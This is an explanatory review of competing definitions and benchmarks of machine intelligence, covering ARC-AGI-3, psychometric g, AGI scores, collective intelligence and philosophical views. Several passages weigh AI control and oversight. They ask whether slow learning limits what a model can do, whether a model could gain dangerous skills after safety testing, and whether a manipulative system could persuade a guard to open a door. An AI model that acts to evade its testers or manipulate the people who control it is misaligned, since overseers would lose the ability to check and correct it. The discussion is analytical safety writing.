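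With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. While playing, it wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In a separate trial, the testers let it run code. In a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat with guards, then a model of how patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is close to what Chollet meant by turning experience into skill. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally uses about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

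Not all recent models can do this. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can be good at working out a rule from examples and still be bad at finding out what to do. Specialised systems have done better than most. Tufa Labs won the Foundation's 2026 contest for open-source programs with 72.56%, though that score is weaker evidence about learning in general because the program was built for these games.

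### What a count of moves leaves out

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* fairly describes the result as human parity on the benchmark. In March it was reasonable to believe that language models could not cope with an unfamiliar game without instructions, but by September they could. The result doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's full sense, because his definition divides by priors and experience, while the test counts only moves made during the game. Astra's priors and experience include its training, which covered far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could also train a model on large numbers of lookalike games, and ARC Prize's analysis doesn't report what OpenAI trained Astra on. Evolution and decades of handling objects prepare people too, and nobody has a convincing way to compare that preparation with a model's.

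One experiment, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, did limit the training, using only the thousand or so ARC puzzles to train a small model from scratch. The model solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1, on which the leading models now score 98.5%, and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers even ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, unsolved as a test of data efficiency if we exclude models trained on vast amounts of other material. The comparison is a little unfair because the small model also lacked the head start that evolution gives a child, but it suggests that much of the leading models' success on these puzzles depends on what they had already learned.

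A model can also reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite end. The Foundation does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, and it is considering how to test open-ended invention and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

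### Whether slow learning was ever a safeguard

On Chollet's view, a machine could outperform people at nearly every existing job and still not surpass them in intelligence, if it had needed a huge number of examples to learn each one. By Bostrom's definition, the same machine might well be a superintelligence. The Foundation reserves the term AGI for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it calls the remaining gap a moving target. Each time machines master one test, the Foundation builds another around tasks they still do poorly. This is sensible for research, but it would not work as a way of deciding when to stop building AI, because the threshold for "surpassing" us would keep rising as machines became more capable.

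The gap offered some protection. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers it well and a program can check their answers exactly, but have limited ability elsewhere. If so, people keep an advantage in situations the machine wasn't prepared for, and they might stop a misbehaving system by doing something it had never encountered. A machine that learns slowly is also easier to test. If it gains new skills only when its owners retrain it, test results remain a fair guide to its abilities until then.

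But this protection was only ever partial, because the harm a machine can do depends on its skill, regardless of how much training it took to acquire. AlphaZero, for example, needed millions of games to learn but still wins. Breaking into computers is the sort of task an inefficient learner can master with enough training, because a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. The owners pay for that training once and can then copy the trained system. The same paper that reported scores below 1% for every frontier model also predicted that AI agents would transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

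Efficient learning doesn't guarantee good aims either. The Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but in these games that means working out what the designers count as a win. As machines learn faster, their makers can rely less on safety tests. A machine that needs fewer tries than a person to master an unfamiliar system could pick up a dangerous skill in use, after it had been tested.

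## Intelligence as the set of abilities measured in people

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence first and then looked for a test, as did Chollet. Psychologists mostly did the reverse. They gave people many different tests, saw which scores were correlated, and inferred the underlying abilities. On this psychometric conception, intelligence is the set of abilities that such testing reveals. This conception is based on more than a century of data, but all the data come from people.

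### How psychologists arrive at a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Scores on different mental tests are almost always positively correlated in this way. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g, for general intelligence, explained this pattern.

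Factor analysis is the method of finding such quantities. Its simplest version finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, this sum accounts for 46% of the variation, and each of the nine remaining dimensions accounts for 6%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the sum's typical share for human tests at 40% to 60%.

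Real tests also form clusters. Someone's vocabulary predicts their general knowledge better than it predicts how well they can picture a rotated object. Psychologists treat each cluster as a broad ability. John Carroll surveyed many studies of test scores and arranged the results in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines this hierarchy with an earlier scheme by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, short-term memory and smell, and more than 80 narrow ones.

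The general factor, g, is real as a statistic. Krakauer notes that it predicts job performance, education and health, and that test batteries built independently yield almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95. It is much less clear whether g is also something in the mind or brain, such as mental energy or efficient neurons. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlap between tests is enough to produce g. If a mind had a thousand small, unrelated processes and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 processes, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor, even though the mind had no general ability.

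### Why machines need not have one

The general factor, g, describes how members of a population differ, so nobody could discover it by testing one person. People's brains share a basic design and develop as a whole, and something about this makes their abilities vary together. Engineers, however, can build a machine that has one ability and lacks the rest. In a population of chess computers, calculators and spelling checkers, skill at one task would not predict skill at another.

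Language models are more alike than that, and their scores do show a general factor. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For the 19 models with complete scores on five of them, one factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than g explains in people. But he gives reasons to interpret this factor differently from g. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, design each one to improve on the last, and aim at benchmarks they already know, so later models tend to do better on every benchmark. After he adjusted for release dates, the figure fell to 77%.

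The share of variation that the common factor explains may also be falling over time. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones, from the period when companies began training models to reason at length. The last figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence. Krakauer also removed the common factor and found that the remaining scores correlated at −0.24 on average. This is not evidence of a trade-off between skills, because when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces the average to be near −0.25, whatever the models are like. The clusters that remain are better evidence, since competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

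When a person is brilliant at mathematics, we have reason to expect at least ordinary competence at most other mental tasks, but we have to check whether the same is true of a machine.

### A score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and proposes a way to test for it. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which the makers of nearly all major IQ tests now draw on. It leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Each of the resulting ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and an AI that scores 100% is an AGI.

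| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so it starts each session without what it picked up in the last one. Users work around this by feeding in the whole history of a project, since models can take in a great deal of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and breaks down on work that takes days or weeks. Both models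 also scored poorly on retrieval, because they make things up. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of a set of very specific factual questions.

The project's website, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although newer models have been released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, rates GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. The increase confirms progress, but we can't tell from it how many of the 43 points missing from GPT-5's score newer models have gained. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, expected most of those points to come from ordinary engineering and thought that only memory storage needed a breakthrough. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance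 by the end of 2030.

The definition names its standard of comparison, which most company definitions do not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits it for this and for its long tradition of testing, but objects that it leaves open whether good answers to prompts are enough or the system must also act unprompted. The standard is higher than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which many people with degrees have not done.

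### What the average hides

Adding up ten scores assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025) rejects this assumption in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* and argues that a mind's abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest can hold back the rest.

Other averages penalise weakness more. To find the geometric mean of ten scores, we multiply them together and take the tenth root. To find the harmonic mean, we divide ten by the sum of their reciprocals. Here is what each gives for a system that is perfect at nine abilities, depending on its score for the tenth:

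| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Without the tenth ability, the same system scores either close to AGI or zero, depending on the average. Fourati treats these averages as cases of one formula, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. It gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1, he rates GPT-5 at 24% and GPT-4 at 7%.

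The criticism is sound, but 24% is not much more reliable than 57%. A single score of zero would make the average zero across half the scale, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when the strict answer is 0. With 1% as the lowest possible score, the geometric mean would be about 39%. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its best version scored about 18%. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the agreement may well be a coincidence.

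The right average depends on whether other abilities can compensate for the missing one. A person born deaf might score zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then give that person no intelligence, which is absurd. Memory storage is a better case for Fourati, since someone who forgot every working day by the next morning could hold few jobs, however clever they were. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point, giving the example of a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage, and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

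In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do not use a total score. The group, which was then at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg, lists ten faculties of its own, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the share of people the system beats at each faculty. They fault earlier efforts for weak comparisons with people, but their own proposal still lacks good tests for several faculties, including learning.

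### The jagged profile

Researchers call an AI system's abilities jagged when they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses in the latest models. They wrote short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of five leading models got wrong and at least three of four people solved without calculators or the internet. They then added three close variants of each question, which made 136 families of four.

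On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under a much harder standard, which required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, these five passed 86% of the families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%. Scores dropped partly because some models got a question right on one try and wrong on the next, and partly because some questions were answered wrong every time. Astra's failures were mostly of the second kind, since it answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four.

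About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, usually by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Many were near misses. Longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with symbols. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. Khoja and Hiscott had described a similar weakness in 2025 models, which scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also exposed consistent weaknesses. In 8% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model repeated something familiar, such as the textbook solution to a riddle whose key detail had changed.

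People are also weak at some tasks, though different ones from the models. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found counting objects and reading text in pictures among the easiest tasks, but the models were weak at both. A machine's abilities look "jagged" when plotted against ours, and ours would look just as uneven if the machine were the baseline.

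The exam also doesn't prove that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the final questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though the selection favoured people. Kelly and colleagues did not test people for consistency, but someone with a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all four in a family right only 68% of the time. The exam does show that the models make mistakes where people don't expect them, so a supervisor who has watched a model reason flawlessly for an hour is unlikely to check whether it counted the mugs correctly.

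### A yardstick with a history

Using people as the standard also raises a less technical problem. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) argues that the concept of intelligence has long been used to rank people and to justify the power of those at the top. Aristotle held that those who lacked reason were slaves by nature. Francis Galton, who tried to show in 1869 that mental ability was inherited, coined the word "eugenics" and wanted to discourage the poor from having children. Lewis Terman, who adapted Alfred Binet's test for Americans in 1916, predicted that testing would reveal large racial differences. Carl Brigham used wartime tests of army recruits to rank Europeans by "race", with Black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but only after it had helped bring about stricter immigration laws.

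Cave believes that this history still affects how people think about AI. It encourages them to credit intelligence with everything good in civilisation, where earlier centuries would have credited much of it to hard work and moral virtue. It also makes them quick to assume that a more intelligent machine would dominate us, because they have learned that intelligent people rule. He suggests this is why the loudest warnings about superintelligence have come from affluent white men, whose position has depended most on a claim to superior intelligence.

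A measure can be useful whatever the motives of those who first used it. Binet's aim, in 1905, was to find children who needed special teaching. Whether test scores predict anything is an empirical question, and Cave says the history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". Similarly, prejudice may explain why some people readily believe that superintelligence is dangerous, but the danger could still be real. Cave's argument is stronger against treating a score as a neutral fact, because somebody decided that a well-educated adult should be the standard, that the examples should be in English, and that knowing history should count while leadership and altruism should not.

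### What a human yardstick misses

The main limitation of the AGI score for deciding whether to build superintelligence is that it stops at human level. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. Kelly and colleagues count AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the field's recent gains, and a model that could make such progress unaided would get the same ten points. GPT-5 got one point for reading speed, although it reads far faster than any person. Percentiles, like IQ scores, have the same ceiling. Measures based on human performance can show when a machine has matched people, but they are nearly useless for measuring how far it has surpassed them.

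This definition also leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention producing images directly and perceiving the world by laser scanning, and they expect AI systems to develop others that fit nowhere on their list. They add that some human abilities may turn out not to matter for machines.

A system with a low total can still have dangerous strengths. For example, a system could have full marks for knowledge, writing, mathematics and reasoning, half marks for working memory and zero for everything else. Its total would be 45%, below GPT-5's, yet it might be very good at finding ways into the computers that run a power grid. Fourati's stricter averaging would make it look even safer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to engineer a pandemic or wage cyberwarfare could arrive before AGI, so a government that waited for a score near 100% might act too late. Gaining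 the last few points may also make a system much more capable. Giving a forgetful but otherwise capable system a working long-term memory would add at most ten points to its total, but it would let the system build on its own experience and carry out plans that take months.

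## Intelligence as plural, collective or more than problem-solving

Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues each give a mind a single score, but disagree about how to calculate it. Other thinkers deny that one scale can rank minds, or believe that any such scale leaves out the most important part of intelligence. Their reasons vary widely and lead to different conclusions about whether to build a superintelligence.

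### Specialists and the no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a forecaster sees Monday's and Tuesday's weather and has to predict Wednesday's. If each day is either dry or wet, there are eight possible outcomes. Here is how three methods do on each:

| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" | "Always dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry, dry, dry | right | wrong | right |
| dry, dry, wet | wrong | right | wrong |
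| dry, wet, dry | wrong | right | right |
| dry, wet, wet | right | wrong | wrong |
| wet, dry, dry | right | wrong | right |
| wet, dry, wet | wrong | right | wrong |
| wet, wet, dry | wrong | right | right |
| wet, wet, wet | right | wrong | wrong |

Each method is right four times out of eight, and no other method could do better. Whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday has two possible outcomes, and any prediction is right for one of them. David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. They extend this result to learning and search in general. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than any other on unseen cases.

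The real world differs from such an average. Weather tends to persist, and if each day has a 70% chance of being like the day before, predicting "same as yesterday" is right 70% of the time, while predicting "opposite of yesterday" is right only 30% of the time. Most of the problems in the average also have no pattern to find. Of all possible thousand-day records of dry and wet weather, fewer than one in 500 have a description at least ten bits shorter than a plain list of the days. A method that exploits the regularities of our world can therefore do well here, even though it does worse in worlds of pure noise.

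In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use the theorems to argue against human-like generality as a goal. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. They think people seem general only because we cannot see our own blind spots. Evolution made us good at walking, seeing and other things we needed to survive, and left us bad at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so on their view he is good at chess only by human standards.

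In place of AGI they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's view, except that they reject people as the benchmark. Because resources are finite, they expect a system that concentrates on one domain to beat one that divides its effort. A machine that had to fold laundry as well as proteins would probably be worse at proteins than AlphaFold, unless it contained something like AlphaFold. They therefore want builders to make specialized systems and combine them.

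The theorems give this proposal little support, since they allow a single method to be good at every problem our world contains, provided it is bad at problems our world doesn't contain. The argument from finite resources is better, but it assumes that effort spent on one task does little to help with the others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and mathematics and programming evidently share a good deal of structure. On ARC-AGI-3, general-purpose models ended up ahead of the program that won the contest for open-source entries.

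They also expect language models to be brittle over long tasks because small errors compound. With a 1% chance of error at each word, a 500-word answer would be error-free less than 1% of the time. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that a model notices and corrects a mistake, as agents must do to finish long programming tasks.

A set of separate specialist programs would be much less worrying than a superintelligence, since a program that can only predict how proteins fold cannot break into a bank. Whether to build only such programs is a policy choice. But a superhuman adaptable intelligence could, by definition, learn to exceed people at anything they do, including deceiving one another and writing malicious software, so it could be about as dangerous as the superintelligence Bostrom describes. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks count as useful, so somebody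 would have to decide.

### Separate intelligences in people

The psychologist Howard Gardner argued in 1983 that people have several intelligences rather than one. Fletcher and Khan list the eight in the theory's later form: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, naturalistic (a feel for living things), interpersonal and intrapersonal (knowledge of oneself). Some of Gardner's best evidence came from people with brain damage. The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin kept composing after strokes left him struggling to speak or understand speech. If one general ability lay behind both language and music, it is hard to see how he could have lost so much of one and kept the other. The psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed three abilities (analytical, creative and practical) and argued that ordinary tests measure mainly the first.

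The main objection to Gardner's theory is that scores on different mental tests correlate, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. One general factor accounted for much of the variation in the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal scores. It accounted for less of the variation in the scores for music, bodily skill and self-knowledge, which depend partly on things other than thinking.

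Both findings can be true. A car's engine can fail while its brakes still work, but cars with good engines tend to have good brakes because the same manufacturers paid for both. Shebalin's case shows that a person can lose one ability and keep another, while the correlations show that people who are strong in one ability are usually strong in others. Gardner was probably right that the mind has distinct parts and wrong to expect that knowing how good one part is would tell us little about the others.

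The abilities that make up intelligence need not occur together in a machine, and different abilities bring different dangers. A system with superhuman logic but no understanding of people might be unable to persuade a guard to open a door, while a system that is brilliant at manipulation might manage it without much logic.

Fletcher and Khan want to combine Gardner's list with an awareness of social, economic, legal, ethical and other considerations, so that AGI would have to cope with situations that have no right answer. This brings back the judgement that Binet put at the centre of intelligence. It also makes testing much harder, because an examiner cannot mark answers right or wrong.

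### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a general intelligence factor in groups instead of individuals. They randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgements and planning a shopping trip, and then played draughts against a computer.

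Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which the researchers called c for collective intelligence, explained 43% of the variation between groups. That percentage is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each factor would explain 20% even if the five tasks were unrelated, and correlations of 0.28 are enough to raise the largest factor's share to about 42%. But c also predicted how well a group played draughts, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation with draughts performance was only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the cleverest member's, and neither differed significantly from zero.

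A second study, of 152 groups, found a similar factor. Again, c predicted performance on a final task, this time architectural design, better than members' own scores did. Across the two studies, c was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26). It was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also had higher c, largely because the women were better at reading emotions.

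Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies with 19 separate samples of groups. Every attempt to reproduce c that involved Woolley or affiliated co-authors succeeded, and every independent attempt failed at least partly. In the pooled results, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, about half what the first study had found. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06, although three earlier reviews of group performance had put that correlation at about 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

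Small samples can mislead in either direction. *High-performing teams* reports no significant link between group scores and turn-taking, emotion-reading or the share of women. Yet its correlation between group scores and emotion-reading was 0.27, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues had found. With only 29 groups, a correlation of that size is not statistically significant.

The kind of task seems to matter a good deal. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of people problems with definite right answers. The pairs' collective scores correlated at 0.65 with their members' individual intelligence, partly because both scores used versions of the same reasoning test. Equal turn-taking made no difference. About a third of the pairs did markedly better than expected from their members' individual scores,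 and in these pairs one person tended to do more of the talking. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that letting the more competent person lead may help on such problems.

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, pooled data from 1,356 groups and now favour a hierarchy with three factors, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning. The hierarchy resembles what psychologists find in individuals. So even if c, the proposed general factor of group intelligence, holds up, it moves the single scale from the person to the group rather than removing it. The evidence still suggests that how people work together matters as well as how clever they are, especially on problems with no single right answer.

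None of these scores measures whether a group beats its best member, which is how *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence in societies of AI agents. Adding more agents, or more capable ones, doesn't guarantee it. A thousand agents that never read one another's output can do no more than a thousand agents working alone. Copying an agent would therefore not be enough to build a collective superintelligence, because the copies would also need a good way to exchange and check work. Safety tests of a single copy could also miss what a well-organised team of copies can do.

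### Language models as print or markets

A social account of intelligence can also apply to a single AI model. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and argue that it is a mistake to see the models primarily as intelligent agents. These older technologies let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without hearing about it. A large model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and on the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers.

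Leaving things out makes such summaries useful, but it can also do harm. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks that reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building up. Farrell and colleagues also expect a model to be more accurate about what is common in its training data than about what is rare or new, so widespread use could make culture more uniform. They think people should ask who owns the models, who gains and who loses, much as people asked about factories and newspapers.

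The case that Farrell and colleagues made in March 2025 against seeing large models as agents has since weakened. They said that intelligent agents act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. GPT-6 Astra did the first three in the small worlds of ARC-AGI-3. It is also not obvious that a summary of human writing would contain a proof that mathematicians had looked for and failed to find, though Farrell and colleagues did expect the models to reveal patterns that no individual could see. Whether the models can design new goals is still disputed. In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still held in *AI as Social Technology* that people who expect large models to become agents with their own motives misunderstand what kind of thing these models are.

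The comparison with print and markets doesn't depend on how that dispute turns out, because a system can be an agent and also change how a society stores and uses knowledge. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an intelligent agent, since human brains have them. They thought such systems were a long way off, so their paper is an argument about what to worry about first and does not show that superintelligence is impossible or safe.

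### Whether society is already a superintelligence

Some writers go further and say superintelligence has existed for centuries. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says it "is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. If so, building a superintelligence would be nothing new, and we could learn what to expect from the history of institutions.

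Organisations can do things that no individual can. Nobody knows how to build an airliner alone, from mining the ore to writing the software, yet companies build hundreds every year. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires outperforming people in virtually all domains, and organisations don't do that. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against some 50,000 people, who discussed the position and voted on each move. The crowd may have played better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won. Committees also write novels poorly, and most institutions are slower than the people in them. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, and that they come closest to collective superintelligence.

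The comparison is also somewhat misleading. Society consists of people, so calling it superhuman means that many people together can do more than one person can. The machines that companies hope to build, and that others fear, would outdo many people together, as DeepMind's definition of ASI requires. We can learn little about such machines from the fact that a country is more capable than any of its citizens.

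*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the related claim that the explosion is already here, in models that reason through a kind of internal debate and in teams of people and AI agents. The existence of such teams doesn't show that each improvement is speeding up the next, which is what Good meant by an intelligence explosion.

Institutions are more useful as a precedent for control. People have lived for centuries with states and companies far more powerful than any individual, and have partly brought them under control. Farrell and colleagues mention editors, libel law, election law and deposit insurance, all of which took sustained effort and needed repeated revision. But a company depends on employees, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and a company staffed by AI agents might have no one who would. Weyl advises keeping digital systems closely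 tied to human participation, because systems separated from people lack the feedback that keeps them stable. AI developers could follow that advice whether or not society counts as a superintelligence.

### Cells, bodies and the space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued in 1984 that researchers should study the whole space of possible minds, including those of animals and machines. He rejected both a sharp line between things that have minds and things that don't, and a smooth scale from less mind to more. The space has many dimensions and many gaps, so it is more useful to ask which abilities a system has, and how each works, than how much mind it has.

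The biologist Michael Levin has looked for intelligence in living tissue. Following the psychologist William James, he defines intelligence as the ability to reach the same end by different means. When Levin's group scrambled the positions of tadpoles' eyes, jaws and other features, the parts took unusual paths and mostly formed an ordinary frog's face. In flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment, the group briefly altered the electrical signalling between cells and produced worms with two heads. When the group later cut these worms again without repeating the treatment, two heads grew back, although the worms' genes had not changed. The tissue seems to store a target shape, which biologists can change.

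Levin thinks people overlook such cases because they recognise intelligence mainly in medium-sized things that move at familiar speeds. Cells also solve problems, but in a space of possible chemical states and body shapes that people cannot see. He compares minds partly by how far their largest goals extend in space and time. A cell may work to keep its chemistry in balance, a tissue may work to finish a limb, and a person may work towards a change in a country's laws that will come after their own death.

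A sceptic will reply that a thermostat also reaches the same temperature by different means. Natural selection gave cells chemical rules that usually produce a frog, and saying that the cells have a goal may add nothing. Levin accepts that thermostats belong near the bottom of the same continuum. His better answer is that biologists worked out what to change to produce a two-headed worm by treating tissue as if it had a target. This result is a good reason to describe cells as pursuing goals, but much weaker evidence that they understand anything.

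If Sloman and Levin are right, people may be bad at noticing intelligence that doesn't resemble their own. Tests modelled on human examinations could miss some of a machine's abilities, particularly in areas like protein chemistry or high-speed trading, where people have few intuitions about what counts as clever. Builders therefore have a reason to study how a system works inside as well as how well it answers questions.

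### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone or anything can understand. His argument starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch takes the brain to be a general-purpose computer, and he thinks people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. If a machine found an explanation, a person could therefore follow it too, perhaps slowly and with many written notes. On this view, the machine could exceed people only in speed and memory, and people can increase their own with better computers.

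This directly challenges Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, usually illustrated by the gap between chimpanzees and people. Deutsch replies that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all. He thinks that once a species can create them, no other mind can reach a higher level, just as no computer is "more universal" than another.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar point against LeCun in December 2025. He argued that brains are general because they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems even if brains are universal computers.

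Simple arithmetic supports their reply. A person working by hand at one step per second, without sleeping, would need 63 years to do what a processor running at two billion cycles per second does in one second. Even then, they could follow every step without understanding them. Deutsch may well be right about what is possible in principle, but someone who would need ten thousand years to understand a machine's plan is in practically the same position as someone who never could. An advantage in speed and memory alone could be enough to win every negotiation and every war.

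By Deutsch's definition, a machine that could create explanations would be a person, and he thinks it would be wrong to enslave it. Such a machine could also criticise the goals its makers gave it. Whether that is reassuring or alarming depends on whether good criticism leads to good goals.

### Intelligence as a whole person's understanding

All these views treat intelligence as something a mind or a group does. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by two of its departments, rejects that assumption. When engineers call a machine intelligent, they mean it produces the right responses, however it does so. According to the Vatican, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others.

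The Vatican's account draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reason from intellect. Reason works step by step towards a judgement, while intellect grasps a truth directly, and reasoning cannot begin without that grasp. Someone can follow every line of a proof and only later see why it has to be true. The Vatican adds that people come to understand much of what they know through experience, such as falling ill or making peace after a quarrel. It also sees intelligence in an artisan's eye for the form hidden in a material, and in a friend's knowledge of the right thing to say. In its fullest sense, it holds, intelligence includes taking delight in what is true and good. On this view, AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and it is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

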